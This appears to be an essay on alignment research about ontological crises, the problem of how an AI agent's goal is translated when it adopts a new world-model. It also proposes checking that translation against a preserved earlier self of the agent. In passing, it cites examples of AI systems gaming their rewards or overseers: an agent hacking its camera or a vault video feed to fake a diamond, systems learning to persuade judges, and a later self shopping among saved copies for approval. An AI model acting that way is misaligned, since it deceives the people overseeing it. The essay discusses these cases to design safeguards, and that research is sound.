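# Asking an AI agent's earlier self to approve its translated goal

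## How a new world-model can leave a goal undefined

An AI agent that plans uses a world-model to predict the results of its actions and a goal to rank those results. If the agent replaces its world-model with a better one, a goal written in the old model's terms may no longer refer to anything, and someone has to translate it. One way to check the translation is to ask the agent's earlier self (the agent before the change, with its old world-model and values) whether it approves. Nobody seems to have published this check as a complete procedure, but its parts appear in separate work on AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

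A world-model, or ontology, is the set of things, properties and laws in terms of which an agent predicts and evaluates. In the simplest mathematical version it comes down to a set of possible states, $O_0$, with probabilities for how one state follows another under each action. A utility function $U$ gives every state in that set a number, and a higher number means a better state. To judge an action $a$, the agent weights each state's number by the probability of ending up there and adds up the results:

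$$EU(a) = \sum_{s \in O_0} P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

It then takes the action with the largest total.

Ordinary learning changes the probabilities of states but not the values $U$ assigns them. An agent that finds out where the coal seams are, for example, will consider some states more likely and others less, but it will value each state as before. If the agent replaces its model, however, the new model has its own set of states, $O_1$, and $U$ assigns no value to any of them. The agent's probabilities now range over $O_1$, so it can't calculate expected utility. It has no rating for the new states, which is different from being unsure how good they are or rating them as bad. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis and pointed out that an agent has to resolve it before it can plan towards its goal. His example was an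 agent that had to keep a region of space at a given temperature, where temperature means the movement of atoms. If that agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what its goal is.

### The diamond agent

The best-known example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment. An agent has the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which it measures by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to (share electrons with) four other carbon atoms. The example is deliberately easy, with none of the vagueness of "happiness" or "fairness". If nobody can carry a goal this precise from one model to another, nobody should expect to succeed with human values.

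Suppose the builders know about atoms but not nuclei. In the agent's model, each atom is a basic object with a type number (carbon is type 6) and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list holds exactly four other type-6 objects. This works until the agent runs experiments, learns that atoms have nuclei, and adopts a model whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model contains no type-6 objects, so the program either stops with an error or returns zero for every possible future, depending on how the programmers wrote the counting rule. If it returns zero, the agent has no reason to choose one action over another.

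The obvious fix in this example is to count nuclei with six protons and some electrons around them, since that is what carbon atoms turned out to be. Arbital calls the general task of making such repairs the "utility rebinding problem". According to the article, no formula for it seems to yield the commonsense result, and there is not even a candidate. De Blanc had offered a method for mapping one model onto another, but only for small models with finitely many states, and he called it ad hoc.

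It is hard to write a formula for the carbon step, even though the step seems obvious. The formula would have to derive a new utility function from the old model, the old utility function and the new model, and do so correctly even for discoveries nobody has made yet. A person who makes the carbon step knows which new thing plays the part of the old one, but none of those inputs contains that knowledge explicitly. Perhaps a program could recover it by comparing behaviour, since six-proton nuclei appear wherever the old model had carbon and form the same bonds. But a neutral carbon atom also has six electrons. An agent that rebinds "carbon" to "atom with six electrons" will get the same count in any electrically neutral sample, but will count a nitrogen atom that has lost an electron as carbon. The old goal contains no instruction about protons and electrons, because the old model had neither.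 It also doesn't settle whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, is carbon in the sense that matters.

So the translation can settle questions of value while appearing to be a purely technical step. Arbital gives the example of chimpanzees. Someone who cares about persons, and then learns that minds consist of parts, may redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities. The new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, whether or not its author considered them.

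A companion article, Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, defends the obvious default, which is that an agent who learns that X consists of Y should value Y as it valued X. A person who treasured warmth, and who then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles, should go on treasuring it, since warm water is as warm as before. The article acknowledges that this is a normative principle that nobody has derived from anything firmer. A confused agent could come to value particle motion, or it could conclude that real warmth never existed and stop caring. Both outcomes are internally consistent, and an agent that has reached either one will be unmoved by arguments for the other, so consistency alone can't determine which the agent should choose. The default also gives no clear answer in messier cases. For example, a person who had thought of the heat of chili peppers and the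 heat of a fireplace as the same thing might learn that they are unrelated physical processes, and could then value either or both.

Still, the carbon step is surely right. It is right because of a judgment that human readers already share, but a designer can't assume that the agent shares it.

### Goals over sensory input

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over the agent's inputs. Whatever physics the agent comes to believe in, its camera keeps delivering the same kind of signal, so the set of possible input sequences stays fixed while everything else in the model changes. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, tries to maximize the values that arrive in its reward channel, and no discovery about nuclei would change what that goal means.

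The drawback of this approach is that the agent cares about its inputs and not about the world. If its goal is to receive camera images of diamonds, it can fully satisfy that goal by seizing control of the camera and feeding it pictures, even if no diamonds exist. De Blanc rejected the approach because the builders want changes in the environment, the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate whatever produces the signal. Present-day systems show a milder version of the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers learned to persuade the people judging them more often, although their answers were right no more often than before. The experiment involved no change of ontology, but it shows what a system can learn when people reward answers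 for seeming correct.

A compromise would be to use sensory data to point at something beyond the senses, so that "diamond" means roughly whatever causes the pictures of diamonds. In the comments under Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used a version of this idea to object to the problem itself. He argued that the agent can relearn what a word refers to under the new physics in the same way it first learned it, and that more likely its beliefs about the referent will change along with its beliefs about physics. He attributed the difficulty largely to the toy example, where it is tempting to write a model of the world by hand and mark the diamonds in it. He did agree that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the real world.

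This is a good objection to hand-written goals, which hardly anyone expects advanced systems to have. But if the agent learns its goal instead, the learning mechanism still has to translate it. Suppose the agent relearns "carbon" from its old samples, which are all electrically neutral. "Has six protons" and "has six electrons" fit those samples equally well, and the mechanism will pick one for reasons that may be unrelated to what the builders wanted.

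### What later work has settled

Arbital's article argues that a change in how an agent represents diamonds is enough to break its goal, even if the agent discovers no new physics. The agent is likely to find a more efficient representation long before it learns anything new about what diamonds consist of. Stuart Armstrong's later work similarly focuses on the step from one imperfect model to the next rather than on the ideal final theory. Armstrong says that a goal has splintered when several reasonable translations all match it in the situations it originally covered but disagree with each other elsewhere.

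This apparently applies even to a trained neural network, into which nobody wrote a world-model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals with a limited failure rate, its behaviour determines an approximate model of how its environment responds to actions. Finding that model is harder. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that engineers have to infer the world-model because the agent learns it during training and they do not craft it. The survey presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt under which an observer can recover exactly the causal structure that bears on an ideal agent's utility. In the survey's worked example, an agent chooses between two medical treatments and the observer already knows what the agent is trying to achieve, but when a goal is still being translated, what the agent is trying to achieve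 is in doubt.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) comes closest to offering a guarantee. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some set of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. In both models, the hidden variables must account for all the dependence between one part of the observations and another. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables Bob uses, exactly when each part of the observations is enough on its own to determine her variable. The standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, widely separated chunks have the same temperature, so any one chunk reveals it, and once the temperature is fixed, the details of one chunk carry no information about the details of another. The theorems also hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

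The diamond agent before the change corresponds to Alice, and the agent after it corresponds to Bob. If "carbon" was a variable of this kind in the old model, then the new model must contain enough information to determine it, which is more than anyone could prove in 2011. But the result covers only observations about which both models make the same predictions, and an agent often changes its model because the old predictions failed. Variables of this kind also do not always exist, so a goal may rest on concepts that the new model is not guaranteed to determine.

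Others have tried to change what a goal is a function of. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* proposes attaching value directly to events that the agent can think about, such as "there is a diamond on the table", instead of deriving it from complete physical descriptions of the universe, so that tables and quarks have equal standing. A reviewer commenting on the essay agreed that the ontology problem is real but found only a hint of a solution, because the essay doesn't specify the language in which the agent states events or how it revises their value as it learns. The reviewer preferred infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory in which what exists depends on which computations are running somewhere in the universe. The discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* briefly gives the theory's answer to the problem, which is to declare a single ontology correct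 and translate the others into it. The theory's main drawback used to be that an agent could never count the running of an extra computation as a loss. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, from April 2025, offers definitions that remove this restriction. Someone would still have to express "diamond" in terms of computations and know whether they had done it correctly.

Much practical work assumes that this problem will not arise. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists "a fundamentally humanish ontology is learned" among the assumptions behind steering language models through their internal representations. There is decent evidence for this in current systems. Wentworth and Lorell cite the human-interpretable structure inside neural networks and the tendency of different networks to converge on similar representations. But the assumption may not continue to hold.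 *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems change the world in ways that alter what value words mean. "Transparency", for instance, once meant giving clear explanations of one's reasoning, but the concept splits when a system can produce clear explanations that are fabricated. On this argument, more training data would not fix the problem, because people would express their preferences in the old vocabulary. The argument is philosophical and doesn't estimate how often such splits occur, but it suggests that retraining is a poor substitute for checking the translation.

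### Who could check a translation

Without a formula, someone has to judge, and the designers are the natural candidates. Arbital's article considers having them inspect the agent's model directly, or having the agent query them when a term becomes ambiguous. To inspect the model, they would need to repeat the work after every shift and read the changes as fast as the agent makes them. To query them, the agent must still be able to find its programmers, and "programmer" is also a term from the old model. The designers can also be wrong about what they see. A discussion titled *How are you dealing with ontology identification* describes a person who gives an AI a high reward because a video feed shows a diamond sitting safely in its vault, when the AI has stolen the diamond and hacked the feed.

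The later self, meaning the agent after it has adopted the new model, would not make that mistake, because it understands protons and knows where the diamond is. But it needs a standard for judging the translated goal, and if it already pursues that goal, it will approve it. For example, an agent that had redefined "carbon" as atoms with six electrons would check its translation and find no error.

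That leaves the earlier self to approve the translation. It still has the original goal, and no translation has changed its values, but its world-model has no concept of a nucleus.

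## What the earlier self is asked to approve

The earlier self can only judge things described in its own terms. If it has no concept of protons, for example, it cannot evaluate a translated goal that counts nuclei with six protons. The proposal is therefore to collect shared cases (situations that both world-models can describe), give the earlier self the old description of each, and compare its judgment with what the translated goal implies under the new description. If they agree closely enough, the earlier self has ratified the translation.

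De Blanc's mapping between models, which the wiki entry *ontological crisis* offers as a way to adapt an agent's utility function, produces a translated goal without requiring anyone to approve it. Other writers have suggested parts of an approval check, which differ in what the earlier self would judge: the value of each case, the rule by which it recognizes the things it values, or the results of letting the later self act. None of these writers presented their suggestion as one version of a common procedure, so grouping them is a reconstruction.

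### Judging the value of each case

The simplest test is to ask the earlier self how much it values each case. Given a jar of diamond dust, a lump of graphite and an empty jar, it applies its utility function to each, counting type-6 atoms with four type-6 neighbours. The later self describes the same three objects in terms of nuclei and electrons and applies the translated goal. The translation passes if both selves assign the same value to each object.

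Stuart Armstrong has given an exact condition for this kind of match. The old model has a set of possible situations, $E$, and a reward function $R$ gives each of them a number, as the utility function does for the diamond agent. The new model has its own set of situations, $E^*$. A map $q$ takes a new situation to the old situation it corresponds to, usually by dropping details. It need not cover all of $E^*$, and $E^*_0$ is the part it does cover. A reward function $R^*$ on the new model is a refactoring of $R$ if

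$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \in E^*_0$$

Here $e^*$ is any single new situation that $q$ covers, and $q(e^*)$ is its old counterpart. The left-hand side is the number the translated goal gives to the new situation, and the right-hand side is the number the old goal gave to the counterpart. Armstrong also requires $q$ to reach every old situation, so that the new model covers at least as much as the old one did. The condition does not constrain the translated goal outside $E^*_0$, so a goal usually has many refactorings.

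In Armstrong's example, the old model describes a gas by its pressure, volume, temperature and amount. The new model adds the volume that a fixed number of the gas's molecules take up, which differs from one gas to another. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen were the same situation in the old model but are different situations in the new one. Since $q$ drops the added quantity, it maps both to the same old situation, and any refactoring has to give them the same reward. So within the range of $q$, a difference that the old model couldn't represent can't affect the reward. If the diamond agent uses a map that leaves out neutrons, carbon-14 counts as carbon. That may well be the right decision, but whoever chose the map made it without the earlier self's involvement.

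Exact equality is too strict in one respect, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no decision. A later self that measures diamond in grams instead of atoms would fail Armstrong's equation while wanting exactly what the earlier self wanted. But comparing only the order of the cases would be too lax. An agent that values the number of grams and an agent that values its square root will rank all jars of diamond identically, but they can disagree about gambles. Suppose each can have 40 grams for certain or a 50% chance of 100 grams and otherwise nothing. The first agent will gamble, because the gamble is worth 50 to it and the certain option 40. The second will take the 40 grams, which are worth about 6.3 to it, while the gamble is worth 5. So the check should either fix a common scale or include gambles among the cases.

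For this value test, the earlier self only has to recognize a case and apply its utility function. It doesn't have to predict anything or understand how its own mind works. There is also good reason to insist on agreement, since Arbital's default is that learning what a thing consists of should not change its value. Arbital compares this to astronomy, where a new theory of the solar system still has to account for the sun appearing to rise and set.

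Asking about cases also avoids a problem with asking about definitions. Arbital gives the example of a person who believes that heat is a fluid called caloric and has built an explicit moral theory on the goodness of that fluid. If asked to approve a definition of heat, this person may well reject "disordered motion of particles" and prefer whatever in modern physics is most like a fluid, such as electricity. But if asked to compare a hot bath with a cold one, they will give answers that fit the particle definition.

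The value test is weak because it checks only the cases on its list. For example, a rule that identifies carbon by its six electrons will pass for every electrically neutral jar in the laboratory, even though it misclassifies carbon ions.

### Judging the labelling rule

A commenter on an essay by Wei Dai, about values that seem to lose their object when a world-model changes, suggested that the agent find the mental procedure behind its judgments that something is an X and describe that procedure in the terms of its new model. The agent can then work out what it would have called an X under the old model, including in situations it had never met. The commenter's example was the physical continuity of a person over time, but the idea also applies to carbon.

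Suppose the diamond agent used to assign type 6 by burning a sample in oxygen and passing the gas through limewater, which turns cloudy if the gas is carbon dioxide. The later self can describe every step in terms of nuclei and electrons, and can predict the result for untested samples. The six-electron rule counts a nitrogen atom that has lost an electron as carbon. In the apparatus, however, that atom would soon pick up an electron and behave like any other nitrogen atom, so the limewater would stay clear. The old procedure therefore labels it nitrogen, and the six-electron rule fails, even though no ion was on the list of cases.

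The same exercise can reveal cases the old rule doesn't settle. Suppose the agent also identified carbon by its atomic weight of about 12 units. An atom of carbon-14 passes the chemical test but fails the weight test. The earlier self never had to decide which test takes priority, because in its experience the two always agreed. It is better to discover this gap than to settle the question unknowingly by choosing a map.

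The rule test requires two judgments. The first is whether the description of the procedure is accurate, that is, whether the agent really went by the limewater. The earlier self may be able to judge this if it has enough insight into its own workings, or an engineer could check by running its old recognition system on test samples. The second is whether the restatement in terms of nuclei and electrons is correct. This is a question of physics that the earlier self can't answer, so the later self has to. This division of labour is sensible, but it means the earlier self approves only the description of the procedure, not the restatement.

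Another participant in the discussion objected that reverse-engineering the procedure is the hard part, and that the suggestion doesn't explain how to do it. They also pointed to cases that the old concepts can't accommodate. Someone who thinks of the mind as a simple soul cannot account for brain damage. Someone who takes persons to be basic objects will see a difference between teleporting a person and destroying the person while printing an exact copy, but there may be no difference in a more advanced physics. The commenter who had made the suggestion agreed that the reverse-engineering was hard. They had also offered a fallback, which they called probably more dangerous, of working out what it was about X that mattered and keeping the value only if it survives that reflection. This is dangerous because it reopens the value itself, and the agent may reason its way out of the goal.

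The procedure would be easier to find if someone had written it down beforehand. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the designers express the goal as specifications that the agent must recognize in whatever model it learns. The paper proposes this to stop agents from deluding themselves about their observations, and shows in two examples that it can. The earlier self could approve the specifications before any change, leaving only the recognition step to check afterwards. But the paper acknowledges that the specifications rest on prior assumptions about the environment, and that the approach fails where no valid assumptions are available. "Carbon is a basic object of type 6" would be a false assumption of this kind.

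A specification could avoid that mistake by staying at a higher level. The tutorial *ontology identification* considers an agent that keeps several levels of description at once. Its goal refers to diamond as the sparkly hard stuff, and a rule connects that concept to new lower levels as the agent discovers them. The earlier self could easily approve such a goal. But the connecting rule is still missing, because the tutorial reports no known formalism for combining levels this way, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

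### Judging the expected outcomes

Sarah Constantin treats a change of concepts as one more action an agent can take. Adopting a new concept will change the agent's behaviour and therefore its results. The agent should predict those results with its current concepts, rate them by its current values, and make the change only if it likes what it expects. She gives the example of a pill that turns people into sociopaths. Anyone who takes it will afterwards be glad to be rid of their concern for others, but the decision is up to the person who hasn't taken it yet, and that person doesn't want to become a sociopath.

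Applied to a translated goal, this means that the earlier self approves if

$$\sum_{s \in O_0} P_0(s \mid \pi_1)\,U(s) \;\geq\; \sum_{s \in O_0} P_0(s \mid \pi_0)\,U(s)$$

where $O_0$ is the old set of states, $U$ the old utility function and $P_0$ the old model's probabilities. The symbol $\pi_1$ stands for the way the later self would behave with the translated goal, and $\pi_0$ for the alternative, such as carrying on with the old model. The choice of alternative matters a good deal, because even a bad translation may look attractive next to an agent that does nothing.

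A follow-up essay, *Extension & Universality* (2015), gives a statistical example. A regression model predicts students' SAT scores from demographic variables, and the best version is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. If adding a new variable reduces that sum, the change is an improvement by the old model's own standard. If someone also changes the standard, so that the model now minimizes the sum of squared errors plus the new variable's coefficient, the change counts as an improvement only if the best model by the new standard also has a smaller sum of squared errors than the original.

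The essay then proposes a stronger test, which accepts only changes that leave the agent making the same best choices when projected back onto the old ontology. It says this claim still needs to be made precise. Taken literally, the claim conflicts with the regression example, because a better model is useful for leading to better choices, which will sometimes be different. If the new physics shows that the western coal seam is richer than the eastern one, the diamond agent should change its mind about where to dig. Requiring the same choices tests the goal only where both models predict the same results from the same actions, since a different choice there must come from a different goal rather than better information.

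The outcome test would catch the six-electron rule if the rule ever affected behaviour. Suppose the later self plans to fill a warehouse with ionized nitrogen because nitrogen is cheap. The earlier self doesn't know what an ion is, but it can recognize that a warehouse of type-7 atoms contains no diamond, so it will reject the plan. If the later self never has a reason to make ions, the error goes unnoticed but does no harm.

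The earlier self has to predict the results of the later self's plan with a world-model that the agent gave up because it was wrong. It can at least read the plan as a series of motor commands if the agent's body stays the same, as de Blanc assumed in his own models. But if the plan is to make carbon by nuclear fusion, the old model, in which atoms never change type, will predict an expensive machine and no new carbon. The earlier self will then veto a plan that would have produced a great deal of diamond, because it can count the gains from a new concept only as far as they appear in the old terms. Constantin recognized a related limit, that people who don't know there are other planets can't want to explore them.

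Giving the earlier self the new evidence without the new concepts could make matters worse. *Ontology identification* describes an agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, its simplest remaining explanation is probably that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. An earlier self that reasoned this way would judge outcomes by what happens in that outer universe, which nobody else believes exists.

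Alternatively, the later self could make the forecast, and the earlier self could judge only a description of the result. Arbital mentions a similar procedure for choosing between methods of extrapolating a person's moral views. If nobody can tell in advance which method would lead to a horrifying outcome, one person could look at the results and make that single choice. The article also notes that ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future where people think so little of a glorious death in battle, and so picked the option that people today consider wrong. This objection is weaker for an agent with a fixed goal, because the check is meant to keep the old goal. But someone still has to translate the forecast into the old model's terms, which requires a map from new states to old ones.

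### When agreement is automatic

The need for a map creates a problem that could make the whole check worthless. De Blanc's method builds the translated goal by composition. It finds a map from new states to old ones, which he calls $\phi$ (it does the work of Armstrong's $q$), and defines the new utility of a state $s^*$ as the old utility of the state it maps to:

$$U'(s^*) = U(\phi(s^*))$$

Suppose the designers want the earlier self to check $U'$. They pick a new state $s^*$ and have to describe it in old terms, so they use the map they already have and show the earlier self $\phi(s^*)$. It answers $U(\phi(s^*))$. They compare this with $U'(s^*)$, which is $U(\phi(s^*))$ by definition, so the two numbers will match for every state, whatever the map is.

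De Blanc's own example shows how bad the map can be. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program found a map that sends each end to the corresponding old end, the second position to the old second, the fourth to the old third, and the middle one to the old second or third with a probability of about one half each. The translated goal is still correct, since it is to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor.

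If the map instead runs backwards, it sends the left end of the new corridor to the right end of the old one, and the translated goal becomes standing at the left. When the designers ask the earlier self about the leftmost position, they use the backward map to describe it as "the right-hand end". The earlier self rates it 1, which matches its rating under the translated goal. All five positions pass in this way, so the earlier self approves the translated goal and the agent walks in the wrong direction.

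De Blanc's program would not choose the backward map, because it selects maps by how well each model can simulate the other and how closely their sensor predictions match. This fit is evidence for the chosen map, but the earlier self's approval adds nothing to it. The fitting is also fallible. The program reached several different local optima from random starting points, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs. The earlier self would have approved a goal composed with any of the discarded maps too. Its automatic approval can reveal little more than whether the programmers carried out the composition correctly.

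The mistake here is to treat a match that $q$ guarantees as evidence that $q$ is right. This is not a flaw in Armstrong's condition, which only defines what it means for a new goal to match an old one, given $q$.

The rule test has the same problem, though less obviously. Once the later self has restated the old labelling procedure in new terms, the restatement assigns an old label to each new situation, so it is also a map. In the discussion of Dai's essay, someone summarized the proposal as composing the utility function with an adaptor, then withdrew the summary because the old ontology sometimes makes no sense. The designers can use the recovered procedure to build the translated goal or to examine it, but if they use it for both, the goal will pass. In the outcome test, a later self that describes its forecast through the map behind its goal would report the backward corridor plan as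 a success.

The check tests the map only if something other than the map links the old description of a case to the new one. A record of what the agent saw and did can provide this link, because each model can interpret it separately. Suppose the record shows that the right-hand end was in the camera's view. The old model places the agent at position four, and the new model places it at position five. The earlier self rates the situation 1 but the backward translation rates it 0, so this single case exposes the error.

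This kind of check can also reveal disagreements that don't result from a mistake. Suppose the goal had been to get as far right as possible, with the four old positions worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. De Blanc's map then gives the middle of the new corridor a value of about 1.5. If the agent starts at the left end and takes two steps right, it reaches the middle, but the old model, given the same record, puts it at position three, worth 2. If it starts at the right end and takes two steps left, it reaches the same place, but the old model puts it at position two, worth 1. The earlier self therefore values the same place differently depending on how the agent got there. If the designers had described that place through the map, both sides would have given it 1.5, and the check would have missed the disagreement.

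## Preserving the earlier self before the change

The agent has already replaced the model its earlier self used by the time there is a translated goal to check. Unless someone kept a copy, nobody can ask the earlier self to approve that goal. The designers therefore have to decide before the change what to save.

The whole earlier self of de Blanc's corridor agent can be written as 48 numbers. Its model of the four-position corridor consists of two tables of transition probabilities (one for stepping left, one for stepping right) and a table with the probability of each camera reading at each position. The other four numbers are the values of the positions. Suppose again that the positions are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, and that the earlier self has to judge a record in which the camera showed the left end, the agent stepped right twice, and the camera then showed neither end.

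If all its parts are preserved, the earlier self places the agent at position three and values that position at 2, as before. Without the camera table, it cannot interpret the readings, and two steps right from an unknown start could end at position three or four. Without the transition tables, "neither end" could mean position two or three. Without the values, it can locate the agent but cannot assign a value to its position.

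The earlier self should also be able to report how uncertain it is, and to give a separate answer when its model rules a record out. Suppose a record contains only the reading "neither end", and the earlier self considers positions two and three equally likely. Its expected value is 1.5, and designers who see only that number may conclude that the earlier self disagrees with a translated goal that assigns 1 or 2. Now suppose the agent starts at the left end of the real, five-position corridor and takes three steps right. The camera still shows neither end, but the old model predicts with certainty that it will show the right end. The record therefore has probability zero under that model, and a program that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule will have to divide by zero. De Blanc's agent has no separate answer for this case, so the designers would have to add one before the change.

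### When the sensors change

Perception is easy to lose because hardware wears out. De Blanc assumes that the agent's possible sensor readings and motor commands never change, and leaves the replacement of sensors and motors as an open problem. This problem may soon be common. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards persistent agents that learn in the field and move between bodies.

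Suppose engineers replace the corridor agent's camera with a rangefinder that reports the distance to the right-hand wall. The saved table covers three camera readings, so it has no entry for a distance such as 6.2 metres. The earlier self still has its goal but can't tell whether the agent has achieved it.

Someone could write a converter from distances to camera readings, but they would have to decide which distances count as the right-hand end. If they use the map that translated the goal to decide, approval becomes automatic again. A better method is to run the camera and the distance sensor together before removing the camera, and fit the converter to the paired readings. That converter will be reliable only in conditions like those of the trial period. New motors cause a similar problem, because the earlier self can't interpret recorded commands that its model doesn't contain.

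### Why it is hard to save values separately

The corridor agent's four values, 0, 1, 2 and 3, could be saved in a separate file, but they would mean little without the tables. Position four is the right-hand end because the camera shows that end when the agent is there, and another step right leaves the agent in place. De Blanc therefore requires a map between models to depend on their structure, not on the states' labels.

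A learned agent may not have a list of values to copy. Arbital describes a problem of unknown representation, in which people know exactly what diamonds are but not how to find them in the agent's model. In a neural network, the same weights can contribute to both predictions and preferences, so there may be no separate part that holds the goal.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues in *Goals That Grow Back*, a 2026 post, that a mind possesses a goal if its other processes would regenerate the goal after someone deleted its explicit statement. He says a person's honesty is more than a stored sentence, because it also includes noticing deception, finding evasion effortful and remembering the harm that lies have caused. He thinks most present-day AI systems don't possess their goals in this way, since a language model's goal is stated in a prompt that anyone could replace with the opposite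 one.

A prompt is easy to save, but its meaning depends on the network that reads it. Given the instruction "protect the customer", one network may withhold bad news while another reports it. So the designers should save the prompt, the network, and any memory that the agent consults.

Goertzel argues for regeneration mostly by analogy with recovery from brain injury, and he says experiments are still to come, but the test he proposes would be useful here. He would copy a system into a sandbox (an isolated environment), delete the goal's statement or some of the memories behind it, and measure whether the goal returns and how quickly. Designers could adapt this to find out what they need to save, by removing one component from a copy and asking the copy about the same cases as before. If removing the memory store changes the copy's verdicts, the store is part of the earlier self. Even if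 the verdicts stay the same, the removed component may still matter for cases nobody tried.

### A working copy or a record of verdicts

The designers can keep the earlier self as a working copy and question it after the change, or collect its verdicts beforehand and keep only those. A copy can judge cases that nobody thought of before the change. If the later self proposes to make diamond from methane, for example, someone can show the copy a sample of the product. But whoever questions the copy can coach it, by choosing flattering descriptions or rewording a question until it says yes. Recorded verdicts avoid this problem if nobody can alter them, but a verdict on graphite and coal may not help with the methane product.

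It is safer to keep both the record and the copy, because the designers can then test the copy against the record. They ask the copy about some of the recorded cases, and if its answers have changed, they know something is wrong with the copy or with how they are asking. They should also restart the copy from the same saved state for each question, so that coaching in one conversation can't carry over to the next. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel proposes a similar arrangement for a different purpose. He would start variants of an AI system from one shared snapshot and give them the same experiences to find out whether a new mechanism improves learning.

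Each recorded verdict should come with the raw sensor data for its case, so that nobody needs a map to work out which situations the verdict covers.

The number of questions needed to make the record depends on the kind of agent. An agent with an explicit utility function can rate 100 cases in 100 steps. If an agent can only say which of two cases it prefers, comparing every pair takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 questions. Sorting the cases takes far fewer, because if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is no need to ask about A and C. The usual estimate for $n$ cases is $n \log_2 n$ comparisons, or roughly 660 for 100 cases.

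The shortcut works only if the preferences are consistent. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will still produce a sorted list if nobody asks about the third pair. The designers can check for this by asking about some of the roughly 4,290 pairs that the sorting skipped. If 2% of those pairs contradict the sorted order, a random sample of 200 will include at least one contradiction about 98% of the time.

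A sorted list also doesn't show how much better one case is than another, which matters for gambles. To measure that, the designers can offer the agent a choice between each case and a gamble that yields either the best case or the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each answer halves the range of possible odds, so seven answers narrow it to less than one percentage point. The 98 cases between the best and the worst therefore require 686 questions. A program can answer that many quickly, and preparing the cases probably takes more work.

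### Permanent records and migration maps

Goertzel also proposes an immutable record of what the predecessor thought of its successor when it committed to the change. This would stop a later self from claiming approval it never had, however well the successor turned out. But the record Goertzel describes is a judgment of the successor as a whole. To check a translated goal, the designers would also need the separate cases and the data behind them, since a general approval doesn't show whether the predecessor ever considered ions.

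He also proposes that engineers who change a structure a value depends on should supply a map from the old structure to the new one, so that repair processes can find where to reattach the value. He compares this to changing the layout of a database. For example, a programmer who splits a "name" column into first and last names also has to write instructions for moving the existing entries. For the diamond agent, the map would show what "type 6" corresponds to in the new structure. Anyone could then inspect that choice, although writing it down doesn't make it correct.

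Goertzel's map runs from old to new, the opposite direction to the map behind a translated goal. De Blanc's program fits a separate map in each direction, and neither is the reverse of the other. The old third position goes to the new fourth with a probability of about 0.72 and to the new middle with a probability of about 0.28. Converting the new middle position into the old model and back returns it to the middle only about 28% of the time, and otherwise almost always moves it to a neighbouring position. De Blanc remarks that a round trip nearly recovers the initial information, which is true of the two ends but not of the middle. Designers should therefore keep the old model in its original form and store the maps beside it. If they keep only a converted version, they may be unable to recover distinctions the earlier self could make.

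Both of Goertzel's ideas are still proposals. His post reports no trial of either one and leaves the equations and proofs to a technical paper. The earlier *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) instead proposes giving the agent goals about its own goals, to preserve key properties of its goal system while it modifies itself. But a metagoal such as "stay close to the intended goal" has to refer to that goal, and a new world-model could break the reference. This is a reason to keep the saved material outside the part of the agent that is changing.

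### Choosing the moment

A copy made too late may already contain the error it is supposed to detect. Suppose the diamond agent has new instruments that count electrons and has started to use "type 6" for any atom with six electrons. A copy made at this point will count ionized nitrogen as carbon, and it will approve a translated goal that does the same. An engineer might miss the problem and assume that the earlier self is still intact, because the agent hasn't yet adopted the full nuclear model.

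The remedy is to save copies regularly and test them on the same set of cases. If the verdicts changed once and stayed changed, the designers can find the change by testing the middle copy and repeating the process on whichever half contains it. With 1,000 copies, this takes about ten rounds. A gradual change is harder to locate because each copy may differ only slightly from the one before.

The oldest copy isn't necessarily the best. It may date from before the agent learned to tell diamond from glass, or before its designers corrected a fault in its goal. A commenter on Goertzel's post points out that his measure detects movement away from a goal but doesn't distinguish damage from justified revision, so an agent with a strongly held value could treat a correction as damage and restore the old goal. Another commenter argues that an agent's baseline identity is one point on a trajectory,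 and that no point has special standing unless an external controller grants it.

That commenter meant this as a difficulty, since an agent with such a controller would be a sophisticated puppet. But this kind of control is roughly the job of designers who are responsible for the agent's goal. They have to say which version had the values they meant to preserve, and a sensible default is the last version they tested and approved before the new learning began. They should choose it before anyone sees its verdict on the translated goal. Otherwise the later self could search the saved copies for one that agrees with it.

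### Reconstructing values from behaviour

If nobody saved the earlier self, its past behaviour may still be on record. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal by finding the utility function that best explains its actions. The later self could apply this method to its own history and look for a goal, stated in terms of the new physics, that explains its past actions. That goal should at least lead to similar behaviour in similar circumstances, and it might extend to situations that the old concepts didn't cover.

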